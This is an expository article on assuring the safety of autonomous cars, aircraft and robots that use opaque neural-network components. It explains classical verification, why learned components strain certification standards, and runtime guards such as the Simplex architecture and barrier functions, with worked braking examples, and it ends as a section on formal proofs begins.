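# Assuring the safety of autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots whose reasoning is opaque

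## How machines are shown to be safe, and what changes when their reasoning is learned

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes, such as a car with automatic braking, an airliner, a warehouse robot or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A fault in one of these machines can kill people, so engineers have to show that it is acceptably safe before it enters service, and in industries such as aviation a regulator checks their work. Engineers developed the methods for doing this around software that people write line by line. They now build more and more parts of these machines by training a neural network on examples until its outputs are good enough. A part built this way is called a learned component. Learned components are usually opaque, meaning that even their own engineers cannot tell from their internals why they produce the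 outputs they do. This opacity is a problem because established safety methods depend on somebody being able to tell.

Opacity makes it harder to check a machine before release, to find the cause when something goes wrong in service, and to satisfy the authority that certifies it. Knowing how engineers gain confidence in a machine they understand makes it easier to see why.

### The classical route

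Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe in general terms the established approach to showing that a system is safe. It requires above all that engineers understand the system almost completely. They must know how it works, what its hazards are and how the design removes or reduces each one, and they must be able to justify their belief that they did all this correctly.

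Safety work begins with hazard analysis. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often the harm would occur and how severe it would be. If fire is a hazard, designers may remove the fuel and ignition sources, then add a suppression system if that is not enough. The suppression system can fail too, which creates new hazards, so they repeat the analysis. Designers also try to keep the parts that deal with hazards small and separate from everything else, because those parts need the most scrutiny and complexity leads to faults.

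One example is an automatic emergency brake that reacts to stopped vehicles. The figures here are chosen for easy arithmetic. The obvious hazard is hitting the vehicle ahead, but adding the brake creates another, that the car stops dead on a clear road with a truck behind it. Engineers derive requirements from these hazards, describing what should happen in the world and leaving open how the software achieves it. At speeds up to 50 km/h on a dry road, the car must stop short of a stationary vehicle in its lane, and it must not brake hard when the lane is clear. These requirements depend on assumptions about the environment, such as that the tyres and road together allow a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Bloomfield and Rushby think that finding and stating such assumptions is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole process. Validation means showing that the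 requirements are right for the real environment.

A specification then fixes what the system itself must do. For the brake it could be a rule: brake fully as soon as the distance d to the vehicle ahead satisfies

d ≤ v²/(2a) + v·t + m

where v is the car's speed, a the deceleration, t the delay before the brakes bite and m a safety margin. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 2 metres, the right-hand side comes to about 20 metres. Programmers turn the rule into code, and the code runs on a computer in the car that receives distances from a radar. That is the implementation.

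Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, but Bloomfield and Rushby use the word more broadly to cover three tasks. One, which they call intent, is showing that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. For the brake, this takes a short physics calculation. The car covers 4.2 metres before the brakes take effect and 13.8 metres while it slows, so it stops with 2 metres to spare, as long as the assumption about grip holds and the radar measures reliably at 20 metres. The requirement not to brake on a clear road needs a further argument about false radar echoes, and the current rule provides no basis for one. Checking intent reveals gaps like this before anyone has written code.

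Correctness means showing that the implementation does what the specification prescribes. Reviewers compare the code with the rule, and testers feed it speeds and distances on either side of the threshold. Innocuity means showing that any part of the implementation that did not come from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a software library, which programmers install whole although they need only a few of its functions. The brake might include a workshop mode that releases the brakes for servicing, and engineers would have to show that this mode cannot start on the road.

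Engineers present the evidence for a machine's safety in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Measurements and test results support small claims, which support larger ones, up to the overall claim that the system is acceptably safe. Tests alone can't establish that overall claim in aviation, because tolerable failure rates are so low that a convincing test would take impractically long. Engineers therefore have to get the rest of their confidence from understanding why the machine works.

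### What training leaves behind

Now suppose the same car must also brake for pedestrians, using a camera. Unlike a radar distance, which is one number that a rule can use directly, a camera image is a few million numbers. Nobody knows how to write rules for detecting a person from those numbers, so the engineers train a neural network to do it.

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In each layer the software multiplies the incoming numbers x by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and passes the result through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero: h = max(0, Wx + b). The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the last layer gives, say, a score for "pedestrian". The weights start out arbitrary. Engineers supply n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and choose a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong an output is. A training algorithm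 computes the average loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_w is the network with weights w. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. Large networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the National Academies point out that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even when it does, nothing guarantees zero loss on new images.

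Nobody states a reason at any point in this procedure. A weight ends up at 0.37 because that value, together with all the others, lowered the average error on the examples. A low error does not show what the outputs depend on. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs whose outputs turned out to depend on snow in the background. A reviewer would have found a line about snow in hand-written code, but a network has no such line, and the error can go undetected in every test where the bears stand in snow.

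Researchers can see that a network extracts informative features from an image, but they struggle to determine exactly what each feature covers, so they cannot inspect the network's internals for gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2024 that others had begun to link clusters of artificial neurons with recognisable concepts, but judged this still some way from the understanding needed for assurance.

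### Kinds of opacity

The word "opacity" covers several conditions with different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in a 2016 article on algorithms that classify and rank, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) both restate her scheme. The simplest is secrecy. A carmaker may withhold its network and training data from outsiders, and a regulator with enough power can end that by ordering disclosure. Another is lack of expertise. An inspector who has every file may still not know how to interpret it, and the remedy is training or hiring someone who does.

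The opacity that troubles safety engineers most comes from scale and complexity. Burrell described it as a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason and assign meaning. Neither disclosure nor expertise removes it, because even the engineers who built the network face it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because their users lack the means to interrogate them, from systems that are opaque in principle, even to their developers. "In principle" may be too strong, since research on interpreting networks continues, but this makes little difference to an engineer who has to certify a machine this year.

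In *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of Europe's approval rules for automated vehicles, Eriksson (2026) adds a fourth kind, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a machine interacts with an open physical environment. For example, a cyclist at a junction slows because the car slowed, and the car then reacts to the cyclist, so neither the software nor the cyclist alone determines the outcome. Héder (2020) had similarly argued that emergent behaviour and the effects of having a body are among the obstacles to transparency inherent in designing autonomous agents, and saw no hope of overcoming many of them. This kind of opacity does not depend on learning, since a car with a hand-written planner would show it too. It matters here because even a perfect method for reading networks would not remove it, and engineers would still have to watch the machine among other road users.

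### Where the classical route breaks

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, list five conflicts between learned components and the way aviation certifies software. All five apply to the pedestrian detector.

The first difficulty with learned components is stating their requirements. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, uses the term "actionable specification" for a statement precise enough to determine which results are right. Such a statement says that if condition ψ holds when the system starts, condition φ holds when it finishes, as the braking rule does. For a network that recognises birds, Goodloe can offer no specification of a hummingbird beyond many gigabytes of pictures. The National Academies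 similarly note that each ordinary component has a written functional specification, while a learned component has a set of training examples instead. That set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two examples gets a response between their labels. Intent verification is difficult here because a collection of photographs cannot be correct and complete with respect to a requirement in the way a formula can.

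Some learned components can still be specified. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can define the right answers and check a network against them, even if its weights are opaque. A missing specification is a separate problem from an opaque network, but perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings from sensor data, has both.

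DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, also requires traceability, meaning links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, so that an engineer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the standard objective by objective in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* and concluded that nobody can do this for weights that an algorithm set automatically. They also considered treating the weights as a data file, like a configuration table, but the standard would then require engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they judged impossible for a large network. The lack of traceability undermines the case for innocuity as well as correctness, because engineers who can't tell which weights serve which requirement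 can't identify the part of the network that serves none.

Existing aviation rules can accommodate learned components mainly where failure would do little harm. Each component is assigned a design assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed, from A, where failure is catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a neural network can satisfy the existing standard at level D if engineers organise its development suitably, because the objectives for detailed, low-level requirements do not apply at that level. They do apply from level C upward, so the argument no longer works there.

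Bezzecchi and colleagues note that once engineers freeze a network's weights, it responds consistently, and its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. But the support for believing that those outputs satisfy the requirement is statistical. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is right to say, quoting a European aviation study, that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical, but its conclusion that a network does not behave deterministically is mostly wrong.

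Structural coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program's code, but it fails for learned components. Ordinary code consists largely of decisions. The brake's program, for example, might apply the brake if the distance is below the threshold, the speed is above 5 km/h, and the driver is not already braking. Coverage tools record which parts of the code the tests reached. An unreached part may mean a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody intended. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires a strict form of coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. In Goodloe's summary, the tests must use every entry and exit point, drive each decision to every outcome, and drive each condition inside a decision to every outcome. The full rule also requires testers to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The braking decision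 has three conditions, so it needs at least four well-chosen tests.

A network's code has hardly any decisions. It multiplies and adds, layer by layer, and every line runs for every image, whatever the image shows. A single photograph of an empty car park therefore gives 100 per cent code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input did this. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure, so a detector with random weights gets the same perfect score as one with carefully trained weights.

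Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by counting the neurons activated instead of the lines of code executed. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) showed that this measure can be very easy to satisfy. Two test images were enough to activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network for reading handwritten digits. Applying MC/DC to the network itself is no more useful, according to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). If the neurons use a smooth function such as tanh, there is no branching and full coverage is trivial. If they use the function that cuts off negative values, each neuron works like a switch, and n switches have up to 2ⁿ settings, far more than testers can work through. Both problems arise because an engineer writes a condition in code to pick out a class of situations, but nobody can specify in advance what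 a single neuron stands for.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data are another problem. An engineer who has tested the braking rule at 40 and 50 km/h knows what it will do at 45, because the physics is the same in between, but testing a detector on two photographs doesn't show how it will handle a third. The National Academies state that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that coverage is itself hard to define, because in data of such high dimension every input is far from every other. A detector that works on clean stop signs in daylight may fail on the same signs in snow or glare. Engineers usually respond by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and speed in which the system is meant to work. Another component must then detect when the car has left that domain, and if that component relies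 on a trained network to recognise fog, it will sometimes fail to do so.

Alarms for novel inputs have a similar weakness. A network learns only the distinctions its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the alarm may not go off. The National Academies conclude that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions about future inputs, which engineers cannot check before deployment. The braking rule also depends on an assumption about grip, but engineers can check it by measuring grip on a test track.

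Finally, the network installed in the vehicle may differ slightly from the one engineers tested. Engineers train and evaluate the network on powerful computers, then install it on a small embedded chip. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain how differences arise in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. To save memory and time, engineers often convert weights to 8-bit integers, which range only from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 overflows. The order of operations can also change the result. In ordinary 64-bit computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can add further differences depending on whether it keeps an intermediate result at high precision or rounds it to store it in memory.

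In *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026), engineers at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute ran the same models with the same conversion scales on seven classes of hardware and found that the integer arithmetic did not carry over reliably from one to another. Designs that use two computers to check each other depend on this arithmetic being consistent. Researchers mostly carry out mathematical proofs for ordinary computers and servers, and *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) warns that a formally verified guarantee can break when the network moves to another platform.

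Of the five failures, this one looks the most tractable, because engineers can compare the installed model with an exact reference, the trained model. Valot and colleagues use this comparison to set an error budget. If the trained model is never wrong by more than E on the test samples, and the installed model never differs from it by more than ε, then the installed model is never wrong by more than E + ε on those samples. Suppose the designers accept an error of up to 2 metres in the estimated distance to a pedestrian, and the trained model errs by at most 1.6 metres. Installation may then add up to 0.4 metres of error. In several industrial cases, the researchers obtained installed models that kept the required properties even at reduced precision. However, the error budget does not cover cases missing from the test set.

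### When no human is there to catch the error

Conventional automation has long relied on the person at the controls as a safety measure outside the software. In the NASA-funded *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), Alves, Bhatt and colleagues studied aircraft systems that take over more of the crew's work, including what would change if an airliner flew with fewer than two pilots. They observed that aviation's existing assurance relies on an orderly transfer of authority, in which a pilot takes over when an automated function reaches its limits. If the pilot's role is reduced or removed, automation has to contain its own failures.

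If an automated function fails at a rate λ and the crew recovers from all but a fraction q of the failures, accidents occur at a rate of λq. Without the crew, they occur at a rate of λ. If the crew had been recovering from 99 failures in 100, the software would have to fail a hundred times less often to keep the accident rate the same without them.

The same NASA project noted that engineers often have to treat learned modules as black boxes, which hampers both formal verification and diagnosis. It suggested that this is hard to avoid because the main reason to use such a module is arguably that nobody can write the desired behaviour as explainable logic. Some of the project's concerns were about systems that keep adapting in flight. Aviation regulators have so far partly addressed these by starting with networks that stay fixed once in service, but the absence of a human remains a problem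 for fixed networks too.

As cars move up the industry's levels of driving automation, the driver has less of a role in catching errors, and the errors become harder to foresee. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays engaged and ready to take control. At Level 3 the driver may disengage but must respond to a request from the car. At Level 4 no human needs to intervene as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to handle. The car also has to handle more kinds of events at each level. An emergency brake deals with one kind, but a car that drives itself has to deal with roadworks, ambulances, a mattress in the lane and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Just thirty features of a scene that can each be present or absent combine in more than a billion ways. The National Academies call such surroundings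 an open world and stress that a machine will meet novel things there even inside its operational design domain.

The National Academies see a fundamental challenge in the different methods, standards and cultures of the machine learning and safety engineering communities, which have little contact with each other, and call for joint research to reconcile the two. They also find that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because the statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee steady performance in every condition of use. More contact between the communities could well improve how engineers specify data and design tests. It is less clear that it would provide the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider central to the classical route, which they think is infeasible for learned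 components.

### Five answers

Any method of assurance has to replace some of that understanding or manage without it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review which found that no single method does this at every level of criticality, and engineers often combine several. They can guard the learned component with a simpler one, verified in the classical way, that checks its actions while the machine runs and overrides any that are unsafe. They can prove mathematically that the network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. They can control the data and the training to find and correct errors in the learning process, an approach that aviation calls learning assurance. They can judge the whole machine by its performance in tests and its safety record in service. Or they can try to make the machine's reasoning readable, so that a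 person can check why it acted as it did.

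## Guarding a learned component with a simpler, verified one

Suppose a neural network flies a small drone, and the drone is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, or geofence. Engineers can enforce this limit without understanding the network. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position, a short program compares it with the boundary, and a conventional guidance system turns the drone back if it comes too close. Bloomfield and Rushby use this example to illustrate what they call the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and rest the safety argument on the simple component that guards it. In the opposite approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, the safety argument relies on the quality of the learned component itself. Most real designs fall between the two.

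A guard only has to check that a property holds in the circumstance that has arisen, whereas classical verification has to show that it holds in every circumstance the machine could meet, which nobody can do for a large network. A guard is also ordinary code, so engineers can trace each line to a requirement and measure test coverage in the usual way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that verifying a guard gets no harder as the guarded controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when they retrain or replace that controller. Designers can sometimes make a simple guard possible by changing the machine's job. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, so that it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

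### The Simplex architecture

The best-known guarded design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha presented in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update running control software. Crenshaw (2008) described it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

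*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The fast program runs inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any. When the program finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to check the order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts it instead. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a human could replace the fast program.

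Controllers are harder to check than sorted lists, because there is usually no quick test of whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. If it could, the command is safe to carry out, even if nobody can tell whether it is correct. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

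In a Simplex design, the high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command u. A monitor takes the machine's current state x (its position, speed and so on) and uses a model of its motion, F, to predict the next state, x′ = F(x, u). Under the switching rule, the command goes through unchanged if x′ lies in a safe set S. Otherwise the monitor discards it and a verified fallback controller acts instead.

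The safety guarantee depends on how engineers define S. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it violates no constraint yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. S must therefore contain only states from which the fallback can keep the machine from ever violating a constraint. The safety proof is then short. The machine starts in S. Each accepted command leads to another state in S, and after a rejected command, the fallback takes over from a state in S and keeps the machine there. The proof assumes that the motion model is accurate, that the sensors report the true state and that the fallback works as designed, but it assumes nothing about the high-performance controller.

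For simple machines, engineers can calculate S in advance as a formula. For complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback from x′ onwards, several times a second, and check that the simulated machine breaks no constraint and ends in a state where it can remain, such as a standstill. Longer simulations give the high-performance controller more freedom but are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors. Hobbs and colleagues point out that with simulation the fallback itself no longer needs verification, because the monitor can store the last recovery manoeuvre that passed the check and follow it if no new one passes. Even a neural network can therefore propose recovery manoeuvres.

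The monitor must also decide when to hand control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so only when the system is both safe and stable. Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same structure for machines that use large general-purpose networks, as one layer of a design that also includes readable symbolic models.

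### How early the guard must act

A learned planner is driving a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The guard can trigger a fallback that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the brakes take effect half a second after the trigger. The car travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres during the delay and v²/(2a) = 225/12 = 18.75 metres while braking, so the guard must trigger the fallback while the obstacle is at least 26.25 metres away.

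If it acts at 20 metres instead, 12.5 metres remain after the delay, and the car hits the obstacle at √(225 − 2 × 6 × 12.5) ≈ 8.7 metres per second, or 31 km/h. The brakes work perfectly, but the switch to the fallback comes too late to prevent the crash.

The figure of 26.25 metres also depends on perfect sensors. If the measured distance may be up to 1 metre too long and the measured speed up to 0.5 metres per second too low, the guard has to allow for a speed of 15.5 metres per second and an obstacle 1 metre closer than measured. The threshold becomes 7.75 + 20.02 + 1, or about 28.8 metres. Road grip makes a bigger difference. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 35.6 metres even with perfect sensors, so a guard set for dry roads would brake more than 9 metres too late.

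### Correcting an action instead of switching controllers

Switching to full braking is drastic when slowing down slightly would be enough. Other guards keep using the learned controller's commands but change them as much as safety requires, and no more. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, researchers call such a guard a shield. It can replace an unsafe action before the machine carries it out, both during training and afterwards.

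For continuous commands such as steering and acceleration, many designers use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The guard allows an action u in state x only if

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action and γ is a positive constant. In words, the machine may approach the boundary, but it must do so more and more slowly as it gets closer, and once there it may not move outward at all. Under this condition h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, so it never falls below zero. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the guard selects the one closest to the learned controller's command, usually by minimising the squared difference between them.

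In the car example, if we ignore the delay, h can be the distance left after full braking: h = d − v²/12. Under an acceleration u, the condition becomes u ≤ 6(γh/v − 1). If γ is 1 per second and v is 15 metres per second, the planner may hold its speed but not accelerate when h is 15 metres. When h is 10 metres, the car has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, and when h is zero it has to brake at the full 6. The intervention grows gradually, whereas the Simplex switch would do nothing until the last moment and then brake fully.

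The hard part is finding a function h for which some action within the limits of real brakes and engines always satisfies the condition. In the car example, the formula for h works because it includes the braking limit. For aircraft, whose motion involves many more variables, engineers can rarely write down such a formula.

Engineers can use a different kind of simple guard when they can list all the right answers. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, relies on lookup tables that are too large for current avionics hardware, and a neural network can store them in compressed form with some errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* examines a design in which engineers compare the network with the full table and put every input it gets wrong into a small table that overrides it. If the full table had 100 million entries and the network reproduced 99 per cent of them, the override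 table would need 1 million. A less accurate network would need a bigger override table, but the combined system would be no less safe. This method requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for recognising pedestrians.

### Trials in the air

The guard with the longest service record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It guards a human pilot and contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, but it has the same structure as Simplex, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

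Before the system entered service, an Air Force and NASA team flew it for 141 hours and tested about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page written around 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Both organisations helped develop the system, so the percentage deserves some caution. The saves are individual events rather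 than estimates, and the Air Force has released cockpit footage of the 2016 recovery. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is going to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

A more recent trial tested a guard based on barrier functions. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy software. Their guard simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

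u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The constant β sets how early the guard takes effect. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, while at the limit λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. Blending avoids the heavy calculation of how h changes with each of the aircraft's eight state variables.

The pilot deliberately tried to fly through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot also flew straight at a geofence. The guard banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary and held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary. In the hardest tests, the guard enforced the geofence, the altitude floor and a load limit of 4 g at the same time.

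Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the measured load exceeded its limit several times by fractions of a g. The guard kept its own commands within the limit, but the aircraft's response overshot because the actuators behave in more complicated ways than the guard's model assumes. The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so engineers must leave a margin for the difference between the model and the aircraft. As with Auto GCAS, the guarded controller was a human pilot. The proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from, and a pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a faulty network might produce command patterns that no pilot would try.

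There is also evidence from learned controllers, mostly on smaller machines. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used a Simplex design to guard a mobile robot path-following controller that had learned by imitating examples. They found that the design kept the system safe even when they injected faults. Singletary and colleagues count aircraft taxiing under a neural network's control among the earlier successes of runtime assurance, the general term for keeping a system safe by checking and correcting it in operation.

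### Standards for drones and layers in nuclear plants

The standards body ASTM International published the first edition of F3269, its guidance on this approach for uncrewed aircraft, in 2017. The standard pairs an unverified function with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues call it the first ASTM standard of its kind. They note that the first edition followed the Simplex pattern, while the second allowed other kinds of guard, such as those that correct commands. They see runtime assurance as a near-term way to certify controllers that engineers cannot verify by established methods.

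F3269 allows several recovery functions, for example one to avoid other aircraft, one to avoid the ground and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. Engineers can verify each separately, but two may need to act at the same time. One existing design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might enter forbidden airspace to avoid a hillside. A single integrated guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

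Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers of protection in nuclear plants: an operational control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within a safe envelope while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to the highest standard. The limitation system matters because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the plant drifts towards a limit ten times a year and the limitation system corrects nine of these drifts. The shutdown system then acts once a year instead of ten times. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, and the demands that reach it are no harder than average, it would fail on average once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000. But those demands may well be harder than average, so Bloomfield and Rushby don't rely on multiplying probabilities like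 this. They expect the limitation system to reduce the number of shutdowns, and base the safety claim on the shutdown system.

They propose a similar arrangement for cars, with a learned driving system, a separately designed safety system that may also use learning, and a conventional emergency brake as the last resort. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that nuclear, aviation and space guidance now converge on an independent runtime check for every consequential action. Their company builds such systems. They acknowledge that the documents they cite range from proposed rules to research papers and do not form a single certification regime.

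### What guards cost

Every safety margin makes false alarms more likely. In the braking example, suppose the learned planner brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, to stop 2 metres short of the obstacle. A guard without a margin for sensor error never intervenes. A guard with the margin applies full braking when the car is 6.8 metres from the obstacle and has slowed to about 19 km/h, even though the sensors are accurate and the planner would have stopped the car safely. Passengers would feel the jolt, and a driver behind might not stop in time.

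The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order, because they took false alarms so seriously. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and so lose its protection. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An automatic recovery that starts later than that isn't a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

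Abrupt interventions are a related problem. A guard may switch back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which is called chatter. This wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues say that guards which correct commands by optimisation avoid chatter, but Jäger and colleagues say they introduce it. The F-16 trial suggests that gradual correction reduces the problem without removing it. The aircraft bounced gently up and down near its altitude limits as control passed between pilot and guard, and the guard took effect further from the floor than it needed to. A stronger backup response would have damped the motion, but the team wanted to leave the pilot more control.

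Designers have several ways to make interventions rarer and milder. They can keep the fallback in control until the danger has clearly passed, as Auto GCAS does, or add a middle layer, as nuclear plants do. Jäger and colleagues note that a Simplex guard must intervene whenever the machine leaves the region from which its fallback can provably recover, so a small proven region causes many needless interventions. Their design calculates the region for current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers, which lets the learned controller operate in a larger region. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car several emergency guards for different conditions, such as a short-range one for dense traffic and a longer-range one for motorways. The component that recognises which conditions apply would also need assurance.

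A guard can also cause accidents. Given faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added hardware and software checks for failed components and implausible data, and the system does not act when it detects a fault in a subsystem it depends on. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. These exclusions are sensible, but each leaves the pilot unprotected, so engineers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

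A guard can also miss hazards it was never designed to detect. An emergency brake deals with obstacles ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They present the opposing view too, that the number of ways to get into danger hardly matters because in the last second a car can only brake or swerve. But the guard must still detect the danger, and detecting anything subtler than a large object ahead usually takes another learned component. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that driving guards mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey within its remaining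 budget.

Some machines have no safe way to stop. A helicopter can land and a car can usually pull over, although stopping can be unsafe for a car too, for instance in the middle lane of a motorway. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. Designers replace the standstill with a motion that the machine can repeat safely, such as circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues simulate a 50-kilogram spacecraft approaching another. The approaching spacecraft's guard accepts a command only if the spacecraft can still reach an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance without using its thrusters. An aeroplane burns fuel as it circles, so its guard can keep it safe only temporarily. Some other system has to land it before the fuel runs out, and that system needs its own safety argument.

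Guards work best when they rarely have to act. If the learned controller keeps pushing the machine to the edge of the safe set, the crude fallback controls the machine much of the time, and any weakness in the guard is much more likely to cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a machine's safety, but say that engineers still need some confidence in the controller it guards.

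## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Researchers in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to prove statements about programs, think engineers can get some confidence in a system's safety by analyzing the neural network itself. A trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function. Engineers may not understand what a particular weight does, but they know its exact value, and a proof needs only the values. A computer can therefore sometimes prove a claim about the network for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

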